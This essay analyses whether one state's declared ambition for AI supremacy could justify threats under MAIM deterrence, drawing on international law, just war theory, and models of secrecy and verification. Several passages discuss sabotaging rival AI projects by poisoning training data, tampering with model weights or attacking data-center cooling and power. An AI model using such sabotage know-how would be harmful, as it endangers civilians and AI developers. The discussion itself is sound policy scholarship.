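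Under MAIM, governments would consider a state's belligerence confirmed if it hardened its project, refused inspections and continued after limited sabotage. Iran has done the first two, and may be doing the third inside Pickaxe Mountain. But a frightened state would do much the same, so these signs are least reliable after an attack, which is when governments would use them to decide whether to escalate.

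Iran was also much weaker than either of the leading AI powers. It had no nuclear weapons, and its air defenses were already in ruins. It still closed the Strait of Hormuz and caused a global fuel crisis, and by November 2026 the Pentagon put the war's cost to the American military at $48.3 billion. China or the United States could do far more damage to a state that bombed its data centers.

Data centers resemble the enrichment plants, which are large, expensive and hard to hide. A trained AI model is more like the missing uranium, which a few trucks could carry and which remains useful after the plant that made it is gone. A model is even easier to move and, unlike uranium, can be copied, so B might destroy every data center on its list without knowing how many copies of the model A still had.

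## Can a statement of ambition justify a threat of force in law or ethics?

The United States and Israel both described their attacks on Iran as self-defense, because international law gives states few other grounds for using force. If B's cabinet wanted to threaten A's data centers over the rally speech, its lawyers would have to find similar grounds, even if B hoped never to carry out the threat.

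### The ban on threats

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. A threat can therefore break the law even if it works and the state that made it never fires a missile.

The International Court of Justice (1996) wrote in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the threat and use of force "stand together," so if it would be illegal to use force in a given case, it is also illegal to threaten it. The opinion is not binding but carries great weight. One of its examples is close to B's plan. A state may not threaten force to make another "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths," and a national program to lead the world in AI is a political and economic path.

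The opinion does not outlaw deterrence. A state may warn that it will defend itself, and the judges did not treat possessing nuclear weapons as a threat in itself. By the same reasoning, A's president did not break Article 2(4) when he promised to "own" superintelligence, since he did not say that A would use force against anyone. Promising to use superintelligence to seize B's islands would have been an illegal threat, but B would still have needed a legal basis for responding with force.

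A state can lawfully use force in another state's territory with that state's consent, with the authorization of the UN Security Council, or in self-defense. The Security Council can act against any "threat to the peace," a broader category than an armed attack, so in principle it could order a state to stop its superintelligence project, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

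That leaves Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." The defending state's response must be necessary and proportionate, and must be reported to the Security Council immediately. In its letter of March 10, 2026, the United States cited Iran's long hostility, its involvement in terrorism and its nuclear ambitions as part of an ongoing attack. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) rejects this argument because the two countries were not fighting when the operation began. B would have even less to cite in its letter, and it could not cite Hendrycks and Khoja's "act of war" claim as existing law.

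In the most disputed part of the 1996 opinion, the judges declined to rule on whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" when its survival was at stake. They split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the matter. MAIM's supporters might cite this part of the opinion, but it left open only what a state may do in self-defense, not whether fear for its survival can replace an armed attack as grounds for it.

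### When is an attack imminent?

Many lawyers accept that a state need not wait to be attacked before using force in self-defense. The classic test comes from an incident in December 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." A rally speech does not meet this test, because it leaves B plenty of time to deliberate.

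D'Alessandra describes two modern readings of imminence. An attack is imminent on the temporal reading if it is already on its way, and on the contextual reading if the threatened state has reached its "last window of opportunity" to prevent it, even if the attack is further off. She thinks Israel and the United States seemed to rely on the contextual reading in June 2025, when experts disagreed about whether the facts supported it. On either reading, she finds no public evidence that an Iranian attack was imminent before the 2026 campaign. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends that campaign and disputes that the absence of an immediate threat made it unjustified.

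Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more detailed test in 2012. He was writing about terrorist groups and other non-state attackers, but his principles have influenced the wider debate. He would judge imminence by how immediate and probable the attack is, whether it is part of a continuing pattern of armed activity, how much damage it would do, and whether the defender is likely to have another chance to act effectively with less harm to others. Under his test, a government need not know exactly where or how the attack will come if it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one.

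The rally speech comes closest to satisfying the damage factor, because a hostile superintelligence might do a great deal of damage. But that danger comes from the technology and would be just as large if the president had said nothing. The speech doesn't make an attack immediate, and A and B have no history of armed clashes. B would also have other chances to act, since A has not yet built anything new. Critics of Bethlehem's principles complained that they reflect what powerful states want the law to be, but even these relatively permissive principles would not support B's case.

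*Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* sets a stricter standard: anticipatory self-defense requires near certainty about when and where an attack will come and who will launch it. Force may count as preventive if the state using it lacks credible evidence that its target has both the capacity and the intent to attack. A promise to dominate AI is some evidence of intent, though not necessarily of an intent to attack, and it is no evidence of the capacity to attack.

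No court could stop B from acting on a weak legal argument, but B might lose its allies' help. According to D'Alessandra, many American allies refused in 2026 to let the United States launch attacks on Iran from bases on their territory. Helping another state commit aggression is itself unlawful, so B's allies would have the same reason to refuse.

### Sanctions, export controls and sabotage

B has more freedom if it responds without force. States may generally choose whom they trade with, so B could respond to the speech by restricting chip exports to A, even if A had done nothing wrong. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had illegally intervened in Nicaragua by arming rebels, but it did not find that the American trade embargo violated the general rule against intervention. The embargo did violate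 a friendship treaty between the two countries, so B would have to check its trade agreements with A.

Other responses would normally be illegal unless B had an excuse. One excuse is that the response is a countermeasure, a step short of force that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoer return to its obligations. If A broke a treaty limiting the size of AI training runs, B might suspend its own obligations to A in response. But no such treaty exists, and A breaks no rule by wanting to lead in AI, so B cannot justify a countermeasure by citing A's speech.

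A plea of necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that act is a state's only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril," as D'Alessandra notes. The plea does not require a prior wrong, and it might suit B better than self-defense because the peril need not be an armed attack. In a 1997 ruling on a Danube dam project, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but it rejected Hungary's plea because the environmental dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain. B could hardly show that A's promise of superintelligence made domination inevitable, and necessity could not excuse an act of aggression in any case.

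Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, ask in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* what the United States could lawfully do about China's announced goal of leading in AI by 2030. They conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, so the United States could not respond in self-defense. In most cases it would not be an unlawful intervention in American affairs either, which rules out countermeasures.

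Corn and Jensen think some sabotage might be lawful, though they do not recommend any. If American hackers secretly corrupted the data that Chinese developers use to train models, this would probably not count as force. It could count as prohibited intervention if the United States meant to coerce China in matters that are China's own to decide, but Corn and Jensen think carefully designed operations could avoid that.

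This reasoning creates a problem for deterrence. A secret operation that slows A down may not be coercive, since A doesn't know that anyone wants it to change its policy. But a deterrent threat works only if A knows what B wants. If B announces that it will corrupt A's training data unless A abandons its plans, the announcement supplies the coercive purpose that a secret operation might have lacked, and could make the sabotage harder to defend in law.

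MAIM covers actions ranging from spying to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes covert options, such as having insiders tamper with an AI system's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), and overt cyberattacks, such as those on cooling systems and nearby power plants. The table gives a rough legal assessment of such responses if B's only grievance is A's declaration.

| B's response | Is it force? | Lawful in response to a declaration alone? |
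|---|---|---|
| Export controls and most direct sanctions | No | Usually, unless a treaty forbids them |
| Espionage | No | No general ban, though A can prosecute the spies |
| Secretly corrupting training data | Probably not | Disputed, and doubtful if the aim is coercive |
| Cyberattack that physically wrecks a cooling system or power plant | Probably | No |
| Missile strike on a data center | Yes | No |

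States have said little about which cyber operations count as a use of force. Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed centrifuges, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially said so.

### Walzer on boasting

Some people, including the political philosopher Michael Walzer, think the law is too strict and that a state may be morally justified in striking earlier than Webster would allow. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer draws the line at "sufficient threat" rather than imminent attack. By this he means a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger, and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk.

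But he writes that the "boastful ranting" of political leaders "isn't in itself threatening," because to pose a threat, a state must also offer injury in some material way. He adds that insults don't justify wars, and that ordinary arms-race preparations don't count as a threat unless they break a formal or tacit limit.

Walzer contrasts his conditions with those of Emer de Vattel, an 18th-century Swiss jurist who would have allowed more preventive wars. Vattel looked for growing power, earlier signs of "rapacity and ambition," and a refusal to give guarantees for the future. Under that test, A's growing strength and its president's announced ambition would both count against it. If A also refused inspections, B could claim it had refused guarantees. Walzer replaced Vattel's signs with stricter ones because he wanted evidence of a present danger instead of a possible future one.

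"We will win" fails Walzer's first condition. A country can win an AI race by selling better products, which may leave the losers poorer than they hoped but does not injure them. "We will dominate our rivals" comes closer, since domination harms those subjected to it, but the speaker could mean market share, military superiority or rule over other countries. Even on the worst reading, B would also need evidence of active preparation. Large data centers alone would not be enough, because A would build them anyway for ordinary commercial reasons and no agreement limits their size.

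The third condition is easier for B to argue, because waiting might greatly increase the danger if a recursion could give A an unbeatable lead within months. But Walzer requires all three conditions, so a short window can't make up for weak evidence that A intends harm. Walzer also objects to killing soldiers who are engaged in legitimate activities and may never threaten anyone, and that objection is stronger for an attack on a data center, where most people are civilians.

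Walzer's example of a justified first strike is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. In the preceding three weeks, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On May 29 President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks that Egypt probably didn't intend to start the war, but that Israel was in real danger and could not keep its reservists mobilized for long.

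Walzer writes that Nasser's speech made the Israeli attack much easier to justify. But he gives more weight to the troop movements, which endangered Israel and, he thinks, had no other, more limited purpose. The speech made worse a danger that was already visible on the border. In a comparable AI case, A would have announced that it would disarm B, built a system designed to disable B's nuclear forces, and begun preparing to use it.

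### The case for a looser rule

In his 2008 book *Striking First*, the international relations scholar Michael Doyle argues that existing standards "do not leave enough time" for states to protect their legitimate interests, as quoted in a critical review from the Cato Institute. He proposes judging threats by lethality, likelihood, legitimacy and legality. According to Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of Preemptive Strikes in New Book*, he would keep the UN standard but allow for the rare case in which a state must act alone.

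Lethality, like L in the earlier decision rule, is the harm the state expects in lives and goods. Likelihood, like p, is the chance that the threat will materialize. Legitimacy covers whether the response is necessary, proportionate and properly considered. B could make a strong case on lethality, because superintelligence might kill or subjugate many people. Its evidence of likelihood would be the speech and whatever it knew about A's laboratories. Its case on legitimacy would be weak while it could still negotiate or restrict chip exports, and its case on legality would be weak because no treaty forbids A's project. Doyle is more open to early action than Walzer, but a declaration would still be only a small part of the evidence he asks for.

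Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane worry less about the exact threshold than about who judges whether a state has met it. Their 2004 proposal, which Banta (2018) groups with Doyle's as "cosmopolitan preventive war," would require a state to present its evidence to the Security Council before acting and to accept an impartial review afterward. If the review found that the danger had not been real, the attacker would face sanctions. States that had wrongly blocked action could also be penalized. If a veto stopped the Security Council from acting, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

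This would discourage attacks based on speeches, since B would know that investigators would ask what A's data centers had been doing. But the review might be harder than the search for weapons in Iraq. Investigators there could establish that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical weapons, but they could not easily establish whether A would have built superintelligence and used it to dominate others if B had not attacked its data centers. The coalition also favors the United States, since China would have to persuade a group made up largely of America's friends if it wanted to stop an American project.

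The strongest objection to requiring imminence is that an AI project may never pass through a stage like the massing of troops. An invading army usually has to move to the border first, but AI researchers might go from a promising experiment to a dominant system within a single building. By the time an attack was imminent in Webster's sense, B might be unable to resist it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on this argument when it invokes Article 51 and provides that the "scale and speed" of the danger may require action before anyone has built a superintelligence.

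Under the draft, parties would also agree not to treat measured action against superintelligence projects as provocation. Such action would be easier to justify among the states that joined, because they would have consented to it in advance, but they would not gain the same right against a state that refused to join. The draft's precedents vary in their legal support. The Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm after the 1991 war, but it did not authorize the Israeli and American bombing of Iran in 2025, and it had condemned Israel's comparable raid on Osirak in Resolution 487.

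The argument from speed is a good reason to define imminence differently for AI, but it supports drawing the line at research activity, not at declared ambitions. B's last chance to stop A might come when A automates its AI research, which could happen before or after any speech about A's ambitions. The draft treaty's protective actions likewise target the development and deployment of superintelligence, not statements.

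### A license for everyone

A moral rule that allows B to attack over a declaration must also allow other states to do the same. The philosopher David Luban argued along these lines in his 2004 article *Preventive War*, written after the invasion of Iraq. He judges rules by what would happen if states generally followed them, and concludes that a general license for preventive war would make wars too frequent and too routine. According to Columbia Law School, Doyle similarly warned that the Bush administration's doctrine could lead to wars between India and Pakistan or between China and Taiwan if every country accepted it.

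The danger is greater if a declared ambition is enough to justify a threat. The United States and China have both declared that they want to lead in AI, so each would have grounds to threaten the other, and any third country with missiles would have grounds to threaten both. Both declarations are public and genuine, so these threats could arise without the kind of factual dispute that governments had over Iraq.

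Luban accepts a narrower doctrine for rogue states, by which he means militaristic governments with an ideology that favors violence, a record of using it and a growing capacity to do serious harm. A boast about AI does not by itself meet any of these conditions. In the abstract of a Russian translation of his article, Luban (2016) excludes wars fought to protect an economic interest in rising living standards. That rules out attacking A because its companies might take B's markets. He also excludes dangers whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate actions, which makes his doctrine harder to use against a state that might lose control of its AI by accident.

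Under his approach, a state that follows a good general rule may be destroyed in the one case where the danger is real. D'Alessandra reports that some scholars see the muted criticism of the 2026 Iran campaign as a sign that governments may be starting to accept "self-preservation" as an exception to the ban on force. A leader who believed that B would cease to exist within a year might reasonably put B's survival ahead of a rule. But such a leader would need far better evidence than a speech, because a rule that allowed an exception whenever a government felt afraid would not restrain that government.

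### Is a threat easier to justify than an attack?

B's president might object that he only wants to make a threat, and that nobody will be hurt if it works. Walzer reluctantly accepted a version of this argument for nuclear deterrence. "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism*. He thought killing millions of civilians would be so terrible that threatening to do it seemed defensible by comparison.

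This distinction has no force in law, because under the 1996 opinion B may not threaten what it may not do. It has some force in ethics, but how much depends on how likely B is to have to act. Suppose B threatens to strike A's largest data center, which would kill 1,000 people, and would carry out the threat half the time if A defied it. If the threat is meant to deter an invasion, and there is a 2 percent chance that A invades anyway, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 10. If it is meant to deter boasts about AI supremacy, and there is an 80 percent chance that A's president makes another one, the expected number is 400. The threat against boasting would also achieve less if it worked, because it would prevent only a statement rather than an invasion.

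If B were bluffing, it would not intend to kill anyone, but its threat would still be illegal, and A would have to prepare as though it were real. To make the bluff convincing, B might have to choose targets, write orders and train officers to obey them. A later president of B could then use those preparations to carry out the attack.

A threat of lawful, limited measures is much easier to justify. B could warn that it will restrict chip exports if A sets up a secret state project, and carrying out the threat would do little harm.

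A threat of force may instead give A a better moral case for striking than B ever had. B's announcement that it will attack A's data centers expresses a manifest intent to injure, which the rally speech did not. If B then moves missiles into range or plants malware in A's power grid, it adds active preparation. A's generals could then tell their president, who had only boasted, that B had met two of Walzer's three conditions and that waiting would make the danger worse.

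## Would threats against declared ambitions drive AI projects into secrecy?

If state B threatened state A for declaring that it sought AI supremacy, A's president could stop mentioning superintelligence in public. He would lose some public support, but A's engineers could continue exactly as before, and A would still have met B's demand. The threat would also change which leaders boast about AI, so B would have to interpret both boasts and silence differently.

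### Who stops boasting

Suppose, as before, that 10 percent of states have a monopoly project. B now threatens to sabotage the AI program of any state that says it will dominate AI. Because states with monopoly projects have more to lose, only 20 percent of them still boast, compared with 60 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 states, 20 of the 100 with projects boast, as do 540 of the 900 without. Of the 560 boasting states, 20 have projects, or 3.6 percent, compared with 80 of the 440 silent states, or 18 percent. The silent states, which B has not threatened, are therefore about five times as likely to have a project as the boasting ones.

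In the earlier example, where there was no threat, 90 percent of states with projects boasted, and so did 80 percent of those without. If B had attacked every state that boasted, it would have attacked 720 states that had no project and overlooked 10 that did. With the threat in place, it would attack 540 states that have no project and overlook 80 that do.

The result depends on which states the threat silences.

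| Response to the threat | States with projects that boast | Other states that boast | Chance of a project after a boast | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| States with projects go quiet most | 20% | 60% | 3.6% | 18% |
| Both groups boast half as often | 45% | 40% | 11% | 9% |
| Other states go quiet most | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |

If the threat makes both groups boast half as often, a boast is just as informative as it was before. If both groups instead boasted at the same rate, B's estimate would stay at 10 percent whether or not it heard a boast.

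Nobody has measured any of these rates, and the 3.6 percent figure assumes that the threat frightens states with monopoly projects more than other states. That assumption would be wrong if B's sabotage also hit ordinary data centers, because a state with a large commercial AI industry and no monopoly project would then have just as much reason to keep quiet. The bottom row could be accurate if states with projects had to advertise them to raise money and recruit staff.

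B could respond by treating silence as suspicious. But states with projects would notice and start talking again, perhaps about sharing AI with the world.

B loses little information if A only stops making speeches, since without the threat a boast raised the estimate by one percentage point. It loses far more if A also hides its budgets, hiring and construction. Iraq moved to a covert weapons program after the 1981 raid, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025. But both were reacting to bombing, and a state threatened only over its speeches could more easily avoid trouble by no longer making them.

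### Why hidden programs can cause wars

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, used a formal model to study wars over military investments that would shift the balance of power. They found that peace prevails if the rival can see every investment, because a state that expects its rival to notice a build-up and attack before it is finished has no reason to begin one. But if the rival might miss the build-up, the state may be tempted to complete it in secret and present it as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

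Suppose A would gain 40 if a secret program succeeded and lose 40 if B attacked and destroyed it. If B were certain to discover the program and attack, A would not start it. If B had only a 20 percent chance of discovering it and attacked only with proof, A could expect to gain 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 40, or 24, by going ahead. B therefore can't be reassured by finding nothing. If B instead attacks on suspicion, once it sees a 20 percent chance that the program exists, four out of five attacks at that threshold will hit a state that has no program. If B has less to lose by attacking, its threshold will be lower, and an even larger share of those attacks will be mistakes.

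B can avoid this without perfect intelligence because, with these figures, A gains nothing from a secret program once B has an even chance of catching it. This supports the part of MAIM that would threaten visible dangerous activity, but counts against any threat that makes activity harder to see.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that works toward nuclear weapons over time while another state observes its progress imperfectly. If they can't reach a deal, the observer waits to attack until success seems imminent. The outcome then depends partly on luck, because neither state controls when the program advances or when the observer finds out. The program may succeed before the observer notices, or the observer may start a "mistaken" war over progress that never happened.

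Bas and Coe also found that intelligence estimates of progress help explain how real disputes over nuclear programs turned out. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, preventive attacks followed in about 6 percent of peacetime cases when a program seemed less than four years from success, compared with 1.9 percent when it seemed further away. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the nearer cases. Attacks were rare even then, and part of the link may exist because governments that already want to attack have a reason to prefer alarming estimates.

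If B behaves like these governments, it will give more weight to its estimate of A's progress than to A's speeches, and secrecy will make that estimate less certain. Suppose B thinks A is four years from superintelligence, give or take one year. B can safely wait three years. If A becomes more secretive and the margin of error grows to three years, B can safely wait only one year, even though its best guess has not changed.

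Openness has a drawback for B too. Bas and Coe argue that better monitoring may encourage proliferation, because an observer who can see that a program is far from success will leave it alone, which gives it more time to succeed unexpectedly. Better monitoring might therefore keep B from starting a mistaken war but still leave it facing a superintelligent A.

### What outsiders can tell about AI progress

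B would struggle to estimate A's progress even if A hid nothing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes four obstacles to the mutual observation that MAIM requires (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

Rivals may watch the wrong things. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, emphasizes computing power, chips and data centers, but Arnold thinks that new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies spent on their leading models. Senior American policymakers said it surprised them. They learned about R1 because DeepSeek published it, and a company that feared sabotage might have kept it secret.

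AI progress might come in bursts too fast for spies and inspectors to track. If one state suspected that a rival was close to a breakthrough, it might attack rather than wait for better information, and the rival, expecting this, might attack first.

The number of laboratories adds to the difficulty. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied European countries. He thinks China has the easier task for now because security at American laboratories is poor and Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies reveal a lot by releasing their models openly.

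The last obstacle Arnold raises is espionage. A spy who learns how close A is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so A can't easily tell whether B is checking on its progress or stealing its methods.

Arnold also expects states to understate their progress. China, for example, might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced and so avoid sabotage. Company heads and politicians currently have more reason to exaggerate, and B can partly correct for that by discounting their claims. Under a threat, some would still exaggerate for voters or investors while others played down their progress, and B would not know which statements to discount.

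Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same reply they gave Rehman and his colleagues, that the danger comes from the race rather than from MAIM. That is a fair answer to most of Arnold's points, since B would have trouble interpreting A's chip purchases under any policy, but it is weaker on the concern that states would understate their progress. A state in an ordinary race might play down its progress to keep its rivals from speeding up, but the threat of sabotage gives it a much stronger reason to do so.

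### Transparency that helps an attacker

MAIM's supporters want rivals to be open with one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the threat of sabotage as leverage for demanding inspections. These would help the state making the threat avoid disabling data centers that only run consumer services. The paper's model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

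But the information that would reassure B could also help it attack. An inspector who confirms that a data center serves ordinary customers will probably also learn how it gets its power and cooling, both of which are targets under MAIM. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn that inspections could expose proprietary algorithms and military vulnerabilities. They add that a state can easily disguise military AI as civilian AI, so even a cooperative A would have to reveal a lot before B believed it.

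Mueller, writing in the same collection, lists concealment and deception among the ordinary defenses against preventive attack. He points out that a state can't protect its AI industry from attack as fully as possible and also leave it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using AI inspectors, which could examine code on site and report only whether a facility was creating dangerous new models. This would expose fewer of A's trade secrets than a human inspection would, but they call the idea speculative. A would also have to trust that the AI inspector reported nothing else.

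Their other answer, already described, is that A would reveal hostile intentions by hardening its project. Hendrycks and Khoja add that hardening would leave A less to spend on research. The argument is strongest for bunkers. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building a data center underground would bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars and take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. B would therefore have years to notice the digging and respond.

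Cheaper precautions are harder for B to interpret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want AI companies to improve their security against terrorists and disloyal employees. If A's companies did so, B would see stricter access rules and fewer leaks, but could not easily tell whether the companies feared terrorists or B. Staying silent about ambitions costs even less and leaves nothing to photograph. And, as with Iran, hardening may reflect fear rather than hostility.

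Good security could also make any attack more violent. *Superintelligence Strategy* favors hacking and covert sabotage over missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if leading projects became highly resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. B would then have to choose between bombing A and doing nothing.

### How much could A hide?

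A large AI project is difficult to hide because it uses so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. To keep each site to 10 megawatts, a country hiding such a project would have to divide those 100,000 chips among at least 13 sites.

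The largest projects would need many more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the biggest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million such chips if current trends hold. At the same power per chip, A would need 325 sites of 10 megawatts each. Epoch AI identifies large data centers mainly by their cooling equipment, which the centers can't run without.

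A could also generate its own power to avoid appearing in grid records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. That would be enough for 100,000 chips but not for 2.5 million, and A would still have to get rid of the heat.

Chips can also be traced. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million probably belong to smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of all the chips to particular buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. *Verifying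 International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' records could reveal more, since data centers need many specialized parts besides chips.

These limits may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as developers learn to get the same performance from fewer chips, finding hidden sites will become unmanageable sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that developers are getting better at training a single model across many small sites.

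A could hide a data center's purpose more easily than the building itself. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has computing power equivalent to 199,000 H100s, uses 237 megawatts and cost $9 billion, but it marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative." AI companies often rent computers from other firms, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that these arrangements are sometimes secret. A could therefore run a monopoly project in a building that B had photographed many times and that also ran chatbots and online shops.

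Secrecy would be harder for a company than for a government, because a company has to attract investors and staff. A start-up that stopped talking about superintelligence would have trouble explaining to investors why it needed billions of dollars, and it might lose ambitious researchers to a competitor that still talked about it. Mueller thinks companies' need for investment gives them strong reasons to promote AGI, and that the US government has a small voice by comparison. A secret government project could rely on taxes and would not need publicity, but it would still need researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that more than 10 percent of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. A secret American project would have to do without many of these researchers.

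A threat against declared ambitions would therefore probably make governments more secretive about their projects than companies. Companies raising money would still declare their ambitions to B, but governments that could fund a monopoly project themselves would declare theirs less often. B's situation would then resemble the example in which silent states were five times as likely as boasters to have a project.

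### Company disclosure and safety frameworks

Some disclosures are much more informative than boasts. Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test their models for and how they will respond if they find any. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have listed among these the ability to automate AI research, the activity that MAIM's supporters most want to deter.

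Suppose one of A's companies reports that its newest model has passed that test. B learns far more from this report than from the rally speech, because it describes a specific result that other researchers may be able to check. But if B's red line covers any claim to be approaching superintelligence, the report could also provoke sabotage. A competitor that never ran the test would be safer because it would have nothing to report. Companies might respond by testing less, describing their thresholds more vaguely or giving the results only to their own government. A law requiring publication would prevent complete silence, but it could not easily stop companies from writing vague reports.

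Satellites could replace some of the lost information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check because company publications are not sufficient evidence of how data centers are developing. But satellite images wouldn't show B a model's test results. Outside scientists and A's own citizens would also lose access to those results, even though B meant to pressure only A's leaders.

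B could promise not to treat safety reports as declarations of ambition. American aviation regulators do something similar when they generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a system run by NASA, because they would rather learn about mistakes than punish them. But B, unlike those regulators, is a rival of those reporting. Its analysts would still read the safety reports, and A's companies could not be sure that an alarming result would have no effect on B's plans.

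## If words are not enough, what should a threat rest on?

If B decides not to threaten A over speeches, it still has to decide what else, if anything, would justify a threat. It could wait until A begins an activity such as intelligence recursion, or until A's words, capability and conduct all point to a monopoly project. Or it could make no threats and rely on reassurance and resilience.

| Policy | What triggers a threat | What B needs to know | Main error it risks |
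|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | A leader promises AI supremacy | What the leader said, in a reliable translation | False positives, against states that only boast |
| Observed activity | Signs that A has begun a recursion | What A's laboratories are doing, early enough to respond | False negatives, if A hides the work or approaches it gradually |
| Words, capability and conduct together | A declares the aim, could achieve it and acts accordingly | All of the above, plus how A responds to offers of talks | False negatives, especially if A stays silent |
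| No threats | Nothing | Enough about A's progress to prepare its own defenses | False negatives, since a real project meets no threat |

The earlier example of 1,000 states, 100 of them with monopoly projects, can show the size of these errors. As before, 90 percent of states with projects boast, and so do 80 percent of the others. Suppose B's spies find signs of a recursion in 60 percent of states with projects and mistakenly report them in 5 percent of the others. Suppose also that 70 percent of states with projects refuse to discuss limits on AI, compared with 20 percent of the others, and that the boasts, spy reports and refusals are independent of one another.

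| Policy | States with projects threatened | Other states threatened | Projects missed | Chance that a threatened state has a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 90 | 720 | 10 | 11% |
| Observed activity | 60 | 45 | 40 | 57% |
| All three together | 38 | 7 | 62 | 84% |
| No threats | 0 | 0 | 100 | n/a |

A threat is much more likely to be justified if B requires a boast, signs of a recursion and a refusal to talk, but the boast adds little. If B required only the other two, it would threaten 42 states with projects and 9 without. Requiring the boast as well would spare two of the innocent states but miss four more projects. It would also let A easily avoid the threat by staying silent. If states with projects learned of the rule and only 20 percent of them still boasted, B would catch just 8 projects. B should therefore let a boast strengthen its case but never require one.

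A threat based on activity depends on what B can see. Barnett and Scher point out that security at A's laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, but weak enough for B to follow A's progress and sabotage it. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high. They favor an international halt to advanced AI development, so they are not neutral judges of the alternatives, but the difficulty they identify is real.

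Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to let rivals tell military AI from civilian AI. The standards would help B interpret A's conduct, but they might not reveal a recursion, which a company could run on civilian chips.

### Matching the response to the danger

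B has options besides a threat or silence. The table below lists a suggested response for each combination of A's declared ambition and capability. Capability is "high" if A could begin a recursion before B could prepare for the consequences.

| | A has declared an ambition to dominate | A has declared no such ambition |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | Ask privately what the statement means and propose limits. If A's conduct also points to a monopoly project, warn of a stated response to a stated activity. | Watch closely, ask what the largest projects are for, and propose inspections and notice of accidents. |
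| **Low capability** | Request clarification through diplomats and keep watching. | Routine monitoring. |

The warning in the top left cell should be about the activity, so that A can comply by changing what it does. It should begin with lawful measures such as export controls, because a threat of force would need legal grounds that a declaration can't provide.

A silent but capable state (top right cell) usually deserves more attention than a boastful but weak one (bottom left). Suppose B estimates a 20 percent chance that a weak but boastful state wants a monopoly, and a 1 percent chance that it could get one within five years if it tried. The combined risk is 0.2 percent. For a silent state with enormous data centers and the best researchers, the figures might be 10 percent and 30 percent. The combined risk is then 3 percent, 15 times as high.

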